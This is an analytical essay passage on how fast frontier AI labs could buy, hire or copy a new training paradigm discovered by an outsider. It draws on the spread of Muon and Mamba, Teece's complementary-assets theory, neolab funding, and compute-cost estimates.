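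Ordinary purchases take longer. AMD signed its agreement with World Labs on 28 September 2026 and completed it 46 days later. Contested purchases can take far longer. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm, and abandoned the deal 17 months later because of opposition from regulators in several countries. A lab in a hurry to acquire a paradigm would probably license it, or hire the team and copy the method without waiting for legal disputes to be settled.

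### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

A lab can copy a published method without the discoverer's consent. One of the best-documented recent cases is Muon, an optimiser (the rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its weights). Most developers had used AdamW or a close variant for years.

The weights between two layers form a grid of numbers, or matrix. Muon keeps a running average, M, of the changes that recent errors call for. Any such matrix splits into three parts:

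M = UΣVᵀ

Here U and V describe directions in which the weights could change, and Σ gives the strength of each. Muon discards the strengths and changes the weights in proportion to UVᵀ. The weights then change as much in directions that would otherwise get very small changes as they do in the others, which helps the model learn less common patterns. Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly.

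Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, introduced a training method called Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. On 4 October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Jordan explained the method in a blog post that December and went to work at OpenAI, which could then learn about Muon directly from him as well as from the post.

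The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a larger test in February 2025, using a model with 16 billion parameters. It estimated that Muon needed about 52% as much training compute as AdamW for the same result. Moonshot first had to make two changes, shrinking the weights slightly at each step and adjusting the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon.

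In larger tests, some of the scores inside the attention layers also grew out of control, which can ruin a training run. Nobody could have found this problem in a 25-minute contest. Moonshot added a rule that scales down the relevant weights whenever a score passes 100.

Muon went from the contest to a trillion-parameter model in about nine months. The method was public, its benefit was easy to measure, and it fit into an ordinary transformer.

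### State-space layers and the open-model lag

State-space layers spread more slowly. In a standard attention layer, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. A state-space layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size, h, and updates it with each new token x:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The first line combines part of the old summary with the new token, and the second produces the layer's output, y. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the work. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, published on 1 December 2023, made this kind of layer much more useful for language by letting the current token influence what the layer keeps and forgets.

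But a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text. In Nvidia's 2024 comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, the pure state-space models struggled with tasks such as finding a number in a long phone book. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat an ordinary transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 standard tests.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, less than four months after the Mamba paper. Tencent used a hybrid for its main reasoning model in March 2025, nearly 16 months after the paper, and IBM moved its Granite models to a hybrid design that October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so they may have adopted state-space layers earlier or decided against them.

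Broader comparisons suggest that rivals close gaps quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Both lags are measured from a public release, so they are a poor guide to how fast rivals could copy an outsider that had released nothing.

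### Why a paradigm would spread more slowly

An engineer can test Muon by changing only the optimiser. The engineer trains the old and new versions on the same data, runs the same tests on both, and can see after a few hours which has the lower error. No team loses its project if the new version does better. A hybrid takes more work, but the engineer can still compare it directly with a transformer.

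A lab copying a new paradigm would have to change many parts at once. A brain-like system might need different training data, have no equivalent of a transformer's error score, and do badly at everything until all the parts were in place. If the copy failed, the lab couldn't easily tell whether the discovery was false or its own staff had made a mistake. Hiring the discoverer would help most here, because they would know what a half-finished version should look like.

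Even public components took 9 to 16 months to reach very large models in these cases, so seven months to obtain and scale a paradigm looks optimistic. But no lab urgently needed Muon or Mamba, because halving training costs a few months late only loses some money. A lab that believed a rival was close to superintelligence could put its best 500 people on the problem. When AI companies hurried to follow o1, most needed less than six months.

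### What a lab could reuse when scaling up

A lab's buildings, power supply and networks would be useful for almost any paradigm, but its chips might not be, because H100s and similar chips get most of their speed from multiplying large matrices. The first version of Mamba made little use of that ability. In May 2024, Dao and Gu published a redesigned version whose central calculation ran two to eight times faster. A paradigm that relied on many small, irregular calculations might use only a fraction of a cluster's computing power until someone redesigned it in the same way.

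However, the outsider would probably face the same inefficiency. If a method wastes 90% of each chip's computing power, a lab with 100,000 chips still has 10,000 times the usable power of a group with ten.

Continual learning would raise serving costs if it changed the weights for each user, because each user would then need a separate copy. Labs save money by having one copy answer many people at once. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so each copy would need 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Developers could reduce the memory needed per user by changing only a small part of the weights, if the method still worked that way.

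How useful a lab's existing data would be depends on the new paradigm. Its huge collections of text would be of little use to an agent that learns from its own experience, which would need simulators instead. World models need video, which gives Google an advantage because it owns YouTube. A method that learned from very little data would make these collections much less valuable.

Labs have also learned how to keep very large training runs going. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, but the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software that saves progress, finds broken chips and restarts the run would help with any paradigm. The code that divides a model among thousands of chips depends more on the model's design, so engineers might have to rewrite much of it for a new paradigm.

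Experienced staff would know how to train a series of increasingly large models and check for problems, but they wouldn't know in advance what those problems would be, as Moonshot's engineers found when the attention scores grew too large. Each unexpected problem can delay the work by weeks. Three months is a plausible time for scaling up a close relative of the transformer, but it would be too short for many designs that share little with it.

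### Whether AI agents would speed up copying

AI agents can now write and run much of the code for an experiment, so both labs and outsiders could work faster. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at Meta and several universities, tested how well agents copy known ideas. The agents had to reproduce 19 of the successive records from the contest that produced Muon. Even with detailed hints, the best agents recovered less than half of the improvement in speed. They used models from the first half of 2025, and agents have become far better at programming since.

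Outsiders can rent many of the same models that labs use, and equal help from those models might favour outsiders. In the first invented case, the lab spent nine months noticing and believing the evidence and seven on technical work. If agents halved the time both sides spend on technical work, the lab would save three and a half months but would still take nine months to notice and believe the evidence.

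| What agents speed up | Take-up time | Exploitation time | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 months | 24 months | Lab, by 8 months |
| Obtaining, scaling and the discoverer's work | 12.5 months | 12 months | Outsider, by half a month |
| The same, and the lab's decision to believe | 9.5 months | 12 months | Lab, by 2.5 months |

In the second row the outsider overtakes the lab because agents shorten all of the outsider's work but only part of the lab's. Managers who take six months to decide become a bigger handicap when everything else speeds up. Agents could also help managers decide faster, by rebuilding and testing outside systems cheaply. If the first test of a claim cost $5,000 instead of the $50,000 in the earlier example, a lab could check 200 claims for $1 million.

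AI agents wouldn't help labs and outsiders equally. A lab can run far more agents than a small group can afford, and can use its newest models before it sells them. It can also cut off a customer, and the major labs' terms forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. But a lab may not know what a small customer is building, and an outsider can switch to an open model, which nobody can take away.

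The labs' training pauses of 2026 probably had little direct effect on exploratory work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Neither company described these pauses as limits on early research into other designs. In September, though, OpenAI said it would also pause other training and tool use by its most capable models. Coding agents depend on tools, so OpenAI researchers exploring a new paradigm may have had to use weaker assistants for a while.

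## What an outsider would need to exploit a discovery alone

Even if no lab has managed to buy, hire or copy its way to a new method, the discoverer still needs chips, staff and money to turn it into a decisive lead. An outsider who can get these only from the labs, or from companies close to them, may be unable to gain that lead before a lab does.

### Why inventors often lose to companies with more assets

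*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece's revision of his 1986 paper, explains why the profit from an invention often goes to a company that didn't invent it. Its main example is the CT scanner. The British company EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, later shared a Nobel Prize. But hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a complex machine, and EMI was slow to see how much this mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold and maintained medical equipment, and could work out the scanner's essential features by examining one. GE began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, GE soon overtook Technicare, and EMI left the business.

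Teece uses the term complementary assets for the things a company needs, besides the invention, to make money from it. Some are generic, like the ordinary equipment used to make running shoes, and an inventor can rent them from many suppliers. Others are specialised, and whoever owns them can demand a large share of the profit. The inventor is in most danger when the invention is easy to copy and needs specialised assets. If it is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build or buy what is missing. Few patents would protect a training method well, so an AI outsider would have to gain that time through secrecy.

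The main complementary assets in AI are compute, engineers, data, distribution and cash. Compute is mostly generic, because cloud companies rent the same chips to anyone who can pay. Very large amounts are scarce, however, and Radical Ventures thinks neolabs now find it harder to secure several years of guaranteed compute than to raise money. Engineers who have managed training on tens of thousands of chips are also scarce, and most work for the labs or have recently left. Outsiders do own some useful data. Goldman reports that Niantic Spatial, a world-model start-up, has more than 30 billion images and 3D scans, largely from people playing Pokémon Go.

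The labs have an enormous advantage in distribution, the means of reaching customers, because hundreds of millions of people already use their products. But Teece was writing about profit, and distribution matters less for exploitation in the sense used here, a decisive lead in capability. EMI needed hospitals to buy its scanners, whereas a group that only wanted to build the most capable system could do without customers for as long as its cash lasted.

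Teece also thinks complementary assets matter less while companies are still trying out rival designs, and become critical once one design wins and mass production begins. A new paradigm would put AI back in the earlier stage, at least for a while. An inventor is more likely to survive that stage if prototypes are cheap. De Havilland's Comet entered service in 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707, but the design had serious flaws and the company couldn't afford to switch to a better one. A discoverer who can train a complete system for a few thousand dollars can afford far more failed designs than one who needs $100 million for each attempt.

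### How OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek got their assets

OpenAI took about four and a half years from its founding in December 2015 to GPT-3 in May 2020. By then it had received roughly $135 million in donations and a promise of $1 billion from Microsoft, which supplied the chips for training GPT-3. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and in September 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Under an October 2025 agreement, it held about 27% of OpenAI and could use the company's models until 2032 and its confidential research methods for a shorter period. A company with enough computers can therefore get legal access to an outsider's methods without buying the outsider. However, Microsoft still relied on OpenAI's models for years, so access alone wasn't enough for it to master the methods.

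Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 and took until March 2024 to release a model, Claude 3 Opus, that outscored GPT-4 on many standard tests. Anthropic had raised about $700 million before ChatGPT appeared, and by then investors had given or promised it more than another $7 billion, much of it from Amazon and Google. Both companies rent chips to Anthropic and build competing models. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no board seat.

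According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion before ChatGPT's release. The same amount would buy much less progress today with the same method. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 300 times as much.

DeepSeek came close to the frontier in 18 months, from its founding in July 2023 to R1 in January 2025, without an outside investor. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for the work and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before American export controls stopped their sale to China. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the language model R1 was built on, used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek also didn't have to discover the basic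 method, because other companies had already published most of it.

None of these companies gained a decisive lead, though OpenAI had a long head start. If the first GPT model, from June 2018, counts as the first evidence for OpenAI's bet on scale, OpenAI took 23 months from then to reach GPT-3. Google took 46 months to publish PaLM, its own giant model, and still caught up. Google had time to catch up partly because each further advance took OpenAI much more compute, and therefore more time and money. A discoverer whose method improved without huge clusters wouldn't face that delay.

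### What the neolabs have raised

Radical Ventures, which put the total at $40 billion for more than 40 neolabs over three years, has invested in several of them, including World Labs, and gains if the market looks large and exciting. The total also depends heavily on which companies count as neolabs. Mirendil, for example, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, wants to use AI for research in biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, has raised $110 million for systems that improve as they work for a company, but the systems can run on the frontier labs' own models.

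Radical Ventures says neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised a smaller sum, $15 billion. That figure is plausible, since seven of the best-known companies (SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, World Labs, AMI Labs, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes) had announced at least $10.5 billion between them by the end of April 2026. But some of that money went to language models. The frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion, about 27 times the $15 billion Radical Ventures reports for the neolabs.

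The table covers four companies that are betting on something else.

| Company | What it is betting on | Money raised | Some of the backers | Public results by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Models of 3D space | $1.23 billion before its sale | AMD, Nvidia, Autodesk | Marble, which generates 3D worlds |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict summaries, not pixels | $1.03 billion | Cathay Innovation, Bezos Expeditions, Eric Schmidt | Research papers, no product |
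| Ineffable | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google, the British government | No widely reported system |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from far less data | $1.18 billion | Index, Lux, Sequoia, GV, Nvidia | Software that keeps chips busier |

World Labs has the most visible results. World Labs (2026) announced a $1 billion funding round in February 2026, when its main product was Marble. It has since released Atlas to developers, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy* (2026). Marble is useful for games, visual effects and robotics. But generating a convincing room is much easier than planning what to do in it, so Marble is only weak evidence that world models can replace language models.

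AMI Labs hasn't reached that stage. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before adding their money, according to StrictlyVC's *Thinking Machines Lands a Huge Deal with Nvidia*. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun was still arguing in July 2026 that language models are a dead end. His co-founder Michael Rabbat has said the company is still researching and building, and has given no date for a product, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave theoretical support to JEPA's training goal but also showed current models are still brittle.

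Ineffable aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Its news since then has mostly been about hiring and computers. One recruit, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning on DeepMind's AlphaStar and in 2025 was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, according to Kahn. He did that work at DeepMind, so Ineffable's strongest evidence so far may be research that a frontier lab already has.

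### Flapping Airplanes and learning from less data

Flapping Airplanes comes closest to the brain-like approach that worries Byrnes. Its founders, Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, estimate that people need 100,000 to a million times less data to learn than current models do. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the founders might replace gradient descent, the method almost all neural networks use to adjust their weights.

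The lower end of the estimate is reasonable for language. A child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, while Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. But this comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain.

The company's valuation rose from $1.5 billion in January 2026 to $6 billion in October. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Index and Lux led the later round, about a year after the company started. The technical result that accompanied the round had little to do with learning from less data. A graphics chip normally runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and part of the chip sits idle between them. The company is building a "megakernel" system that combines the work into one program. *AI startup Flapping Airplanes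 raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* (UA.News) reports the founders' claim that the system can train a model, answer users and run video games at the same time. Running these tasks together can keep more of the chip busy, because some mostly wait for data from memory while others mostly calculate.

If the claim is true, the company can do more research with each chip, but its models don't necessarily need less data. The general technique wasn't secret. Months before Ben Spector co-founded the company, he, Juravsky and other Stanford colleagues published a megakernel for running a small language model (*Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, 2025). The labs can study that work, but they may know much less about any new learning algorithm.

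### What the investments show

Investors have been willing to fund ideas that get little money from the labs. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* argues that corporate politics favours fashionable ideas over radical ones that may take years to prove their worth. GV's *Better Wings* goes further and accuses the major labs of "scale orthodoxy", even though GV belongs to Google's parent company. Both firms are promoting a company they partly own, but their investment makes their doubts about the labs more credible than an essay alone would.

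The market could therefore be good at finding new paradigms without the labs absorbing any of them. Christiano's argument partly predicts this, since people are paying for early versions long before they work well. His argument doesn't require the money to go to a frontier lab. If a neolab discovered the paradigm and raised enough to develop it, the market would have funded the new paradigm, but the labs could still lose to the neolab.

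Investors could accept these valuations even if they thought each method would probably fail. Suppose success would make Ineffable worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless. At a valuation of $5.1 billion, its investors would break even if the chance of success were about 0.5%, ignoring dilution from later share sales. They may also expect a large company to buy Ineffable for its staff if the research fails, which would justify investing at an even lower chance of success.

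A well-known founder makes such a bet easier. Heather Gorham, then at the investment firm Flying Fish, approached David Silver in early 2024 in case he ever left DeepMind to start a company, according to Kahn. Her firm later became Ineffable's first investor. The founders of Flapping Airplanes were much less famous, but one of them, Ben Spector, had already started Prod, an incubator that helped launch companies such as Cursor. These cases are weak evidence of how investors would treat a good result from somebody they had never heard of.

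### What chip and cloud companies can see

Nvidia has backed at least three of the four companies in the table. Its venture arm put at least $250 million into Ineffable, according to a report that Quartz (2026) cites. Nvidia also sells chips to the frontier labs, but it has little reason to pass a neolab's secrets to them, because it benefits from having many competing customers.

Google's position is different because it owns a frontier lab. It is an investor in Ineffable, so it probably sees the company's plans and accounts, and it may have seen a demonstration before investing. It is also Ineffable's cloud supplier, so it knows how many chips the company uses and when, though such contracts normally prevent a supplier from reading the customer's code. A sudden request for ten times as many chips would suggest that an experiment had gone well.

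Teece warns inventors that a partner may copy their technology and become a competitor. The danger is greatest when the partner has the skill to copy it and owns an asset that nobody else can supply. Google's DeepMind has the skill, but Ineffable could rent chips from another company if it distrusted Google. The British Business Bank has invested $20 million in Ineffable, and the government's Sovereign AI initiative is also investing, Muvija M reported for Reuters. This public money is too little to replace Google and Nvidia, but a government that wants to keep an AI company at home might object if a foreign lab tried to buy it.

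Such a relationship can lead to an agreed acquisition, as it did for World Labs. AMD, already a technical partner, invested in February 2026 and agreed to buy the whole company that September. Under the agreement, Fei-Fei Li would become AMD's chief scientist once the deal closed, according to InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026). The buyer owned a complementary asset, as Teece's theory would predict, but it was a chip designer, not a frontier lab.

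### How much compute the method needs

How much an outsider depends on all these companies varies greatly with how much compute the method needs. The table compares a method that needs a frontier-scale cluster, one that needs about as much compute as GPT-4, and one that needs as little as Byrnes guesses. It assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its usual peak, and costs $2 an hour to rent.

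| | Frontier-scale cluster | Large rented cluster | A few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one training run | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 14 million | 14,000 |
| Rent | $140 million | $28 million | $28,000 |
| Time | 96 days on 30,000 chips | 116 days on 5,000 chips | 58 days on 10 chips |
| Rent if experiments raise the total tenfold | $1.4 billion | $280 million | $280,000 |
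| Who has to cooperate | Major investors and a very large cloud or chip company | Investors and one of many cloud companies | Nobody outside the group |

The final training run is usually a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other work, not for the final training runs of the models it released. The tenfold increase in the table is an assumption, and a new paradigm could need even more failed attempts.

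#### A frontier-scale cluster

AMI Labs, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes have each raised a little over $1 billion. Any of them could pay for one run at this scale, but probably not for salaries and all the earlier experiments as well. It would need to raise more, and investors would want evidence that the method improves with scale. A lab would want the same evidence before making a large commitment, so an outsider who has convinced investors will probably find it easy to convince a lab.

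An outsider would also struggle to get 30,000 chips without dealing with a company close to the frontier labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are among the few that can supply so many, and all three own shares in frontier labs or run their own. If raising the money and reserving the chips took six months, the outsider would need more than nine months to complete its first full-scale run. A lab with the recipe could start at once and, with 100,000 chips, finish in about a month. The labs would therefore have several chances to buy the outsider, invest in it or overtake it.

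#### A large rented cluster

The neolab wave makes the biggest difference here. Ten years ago, an outsider who needed $280 million for an unproven method would probably have had to sell itself to a company like Google. Several neolabs now have that much money, and they can rent 5,000 chips from specialised cloud companies that don't build leading models, without showing a frontier lab their work.

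The labs would still hear about the funding, and perhaps about the chips, but this wouldn't give them any control over the discovery. They would have to hire someone who knew the recipe, persuade the founders to sell, or work out the recipe themselves. They could then scale it quickly. A run that took the outsider 116 days on 5,000 chips would take about six days on 100,000, provided the method used the larger cluster equally well, so a lab that obtained the recipe in the middle of the outsider's run could finish first. An outsider like DeepSeek, with a rich parent company and its own chips, would give the labs less warning because it wouldn't need to approach investors or cloud companies.

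#### A few chips

If the method needed only ten chips, a small group could buy them for a few hundred thousand dollars and run them in an office. It wouldn't need investors or a cloud company, and might not even need employees. Byrnes expects the final run to be quicker and cheaper than in the table, but the founders could pay for it themselves at either price. The labs would benefit from their enormous clusters only if the group published its work or somebody leaked it.

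The group might still need help after training. Suppose the new system is as capable as a good human programmer, and each copy runs on one H100. Running 10,000 copies for a year would cost about $175 million, far more than training it did. A lab that discovered the same method could immediately put 100,000 copies to work on improving it. One human-level system wouldn't give the outsider a decisive lead over companies with thousands of good researchers and vast clusters.

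But the group could earn the money quickly. If it sold each copy's work for $50 an hour, a month's income from ten copies would pay for 250 chips the next month, and the income from those would pay for 6,250 the month after. In practice, finding customers and chips would slow this down. Customers would notice that an unknown company could do so much programming so cheaply, and might tell others. The labs would then have strong evidence that the method worked, but only weeks or months to get the recipe.

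Byrnes expects the system to go far beyond human level with little more work, in which case the group might not need thousands of copies or any customers. If he is wrong about that but right about the cost of training, the group would need more chips, which would give the labs one late chance to respond. But a cloud company might not find it strange if a small start-up suddenly rented 6,000 chips, since dozens of ordinary AI start-ups place orders that large.
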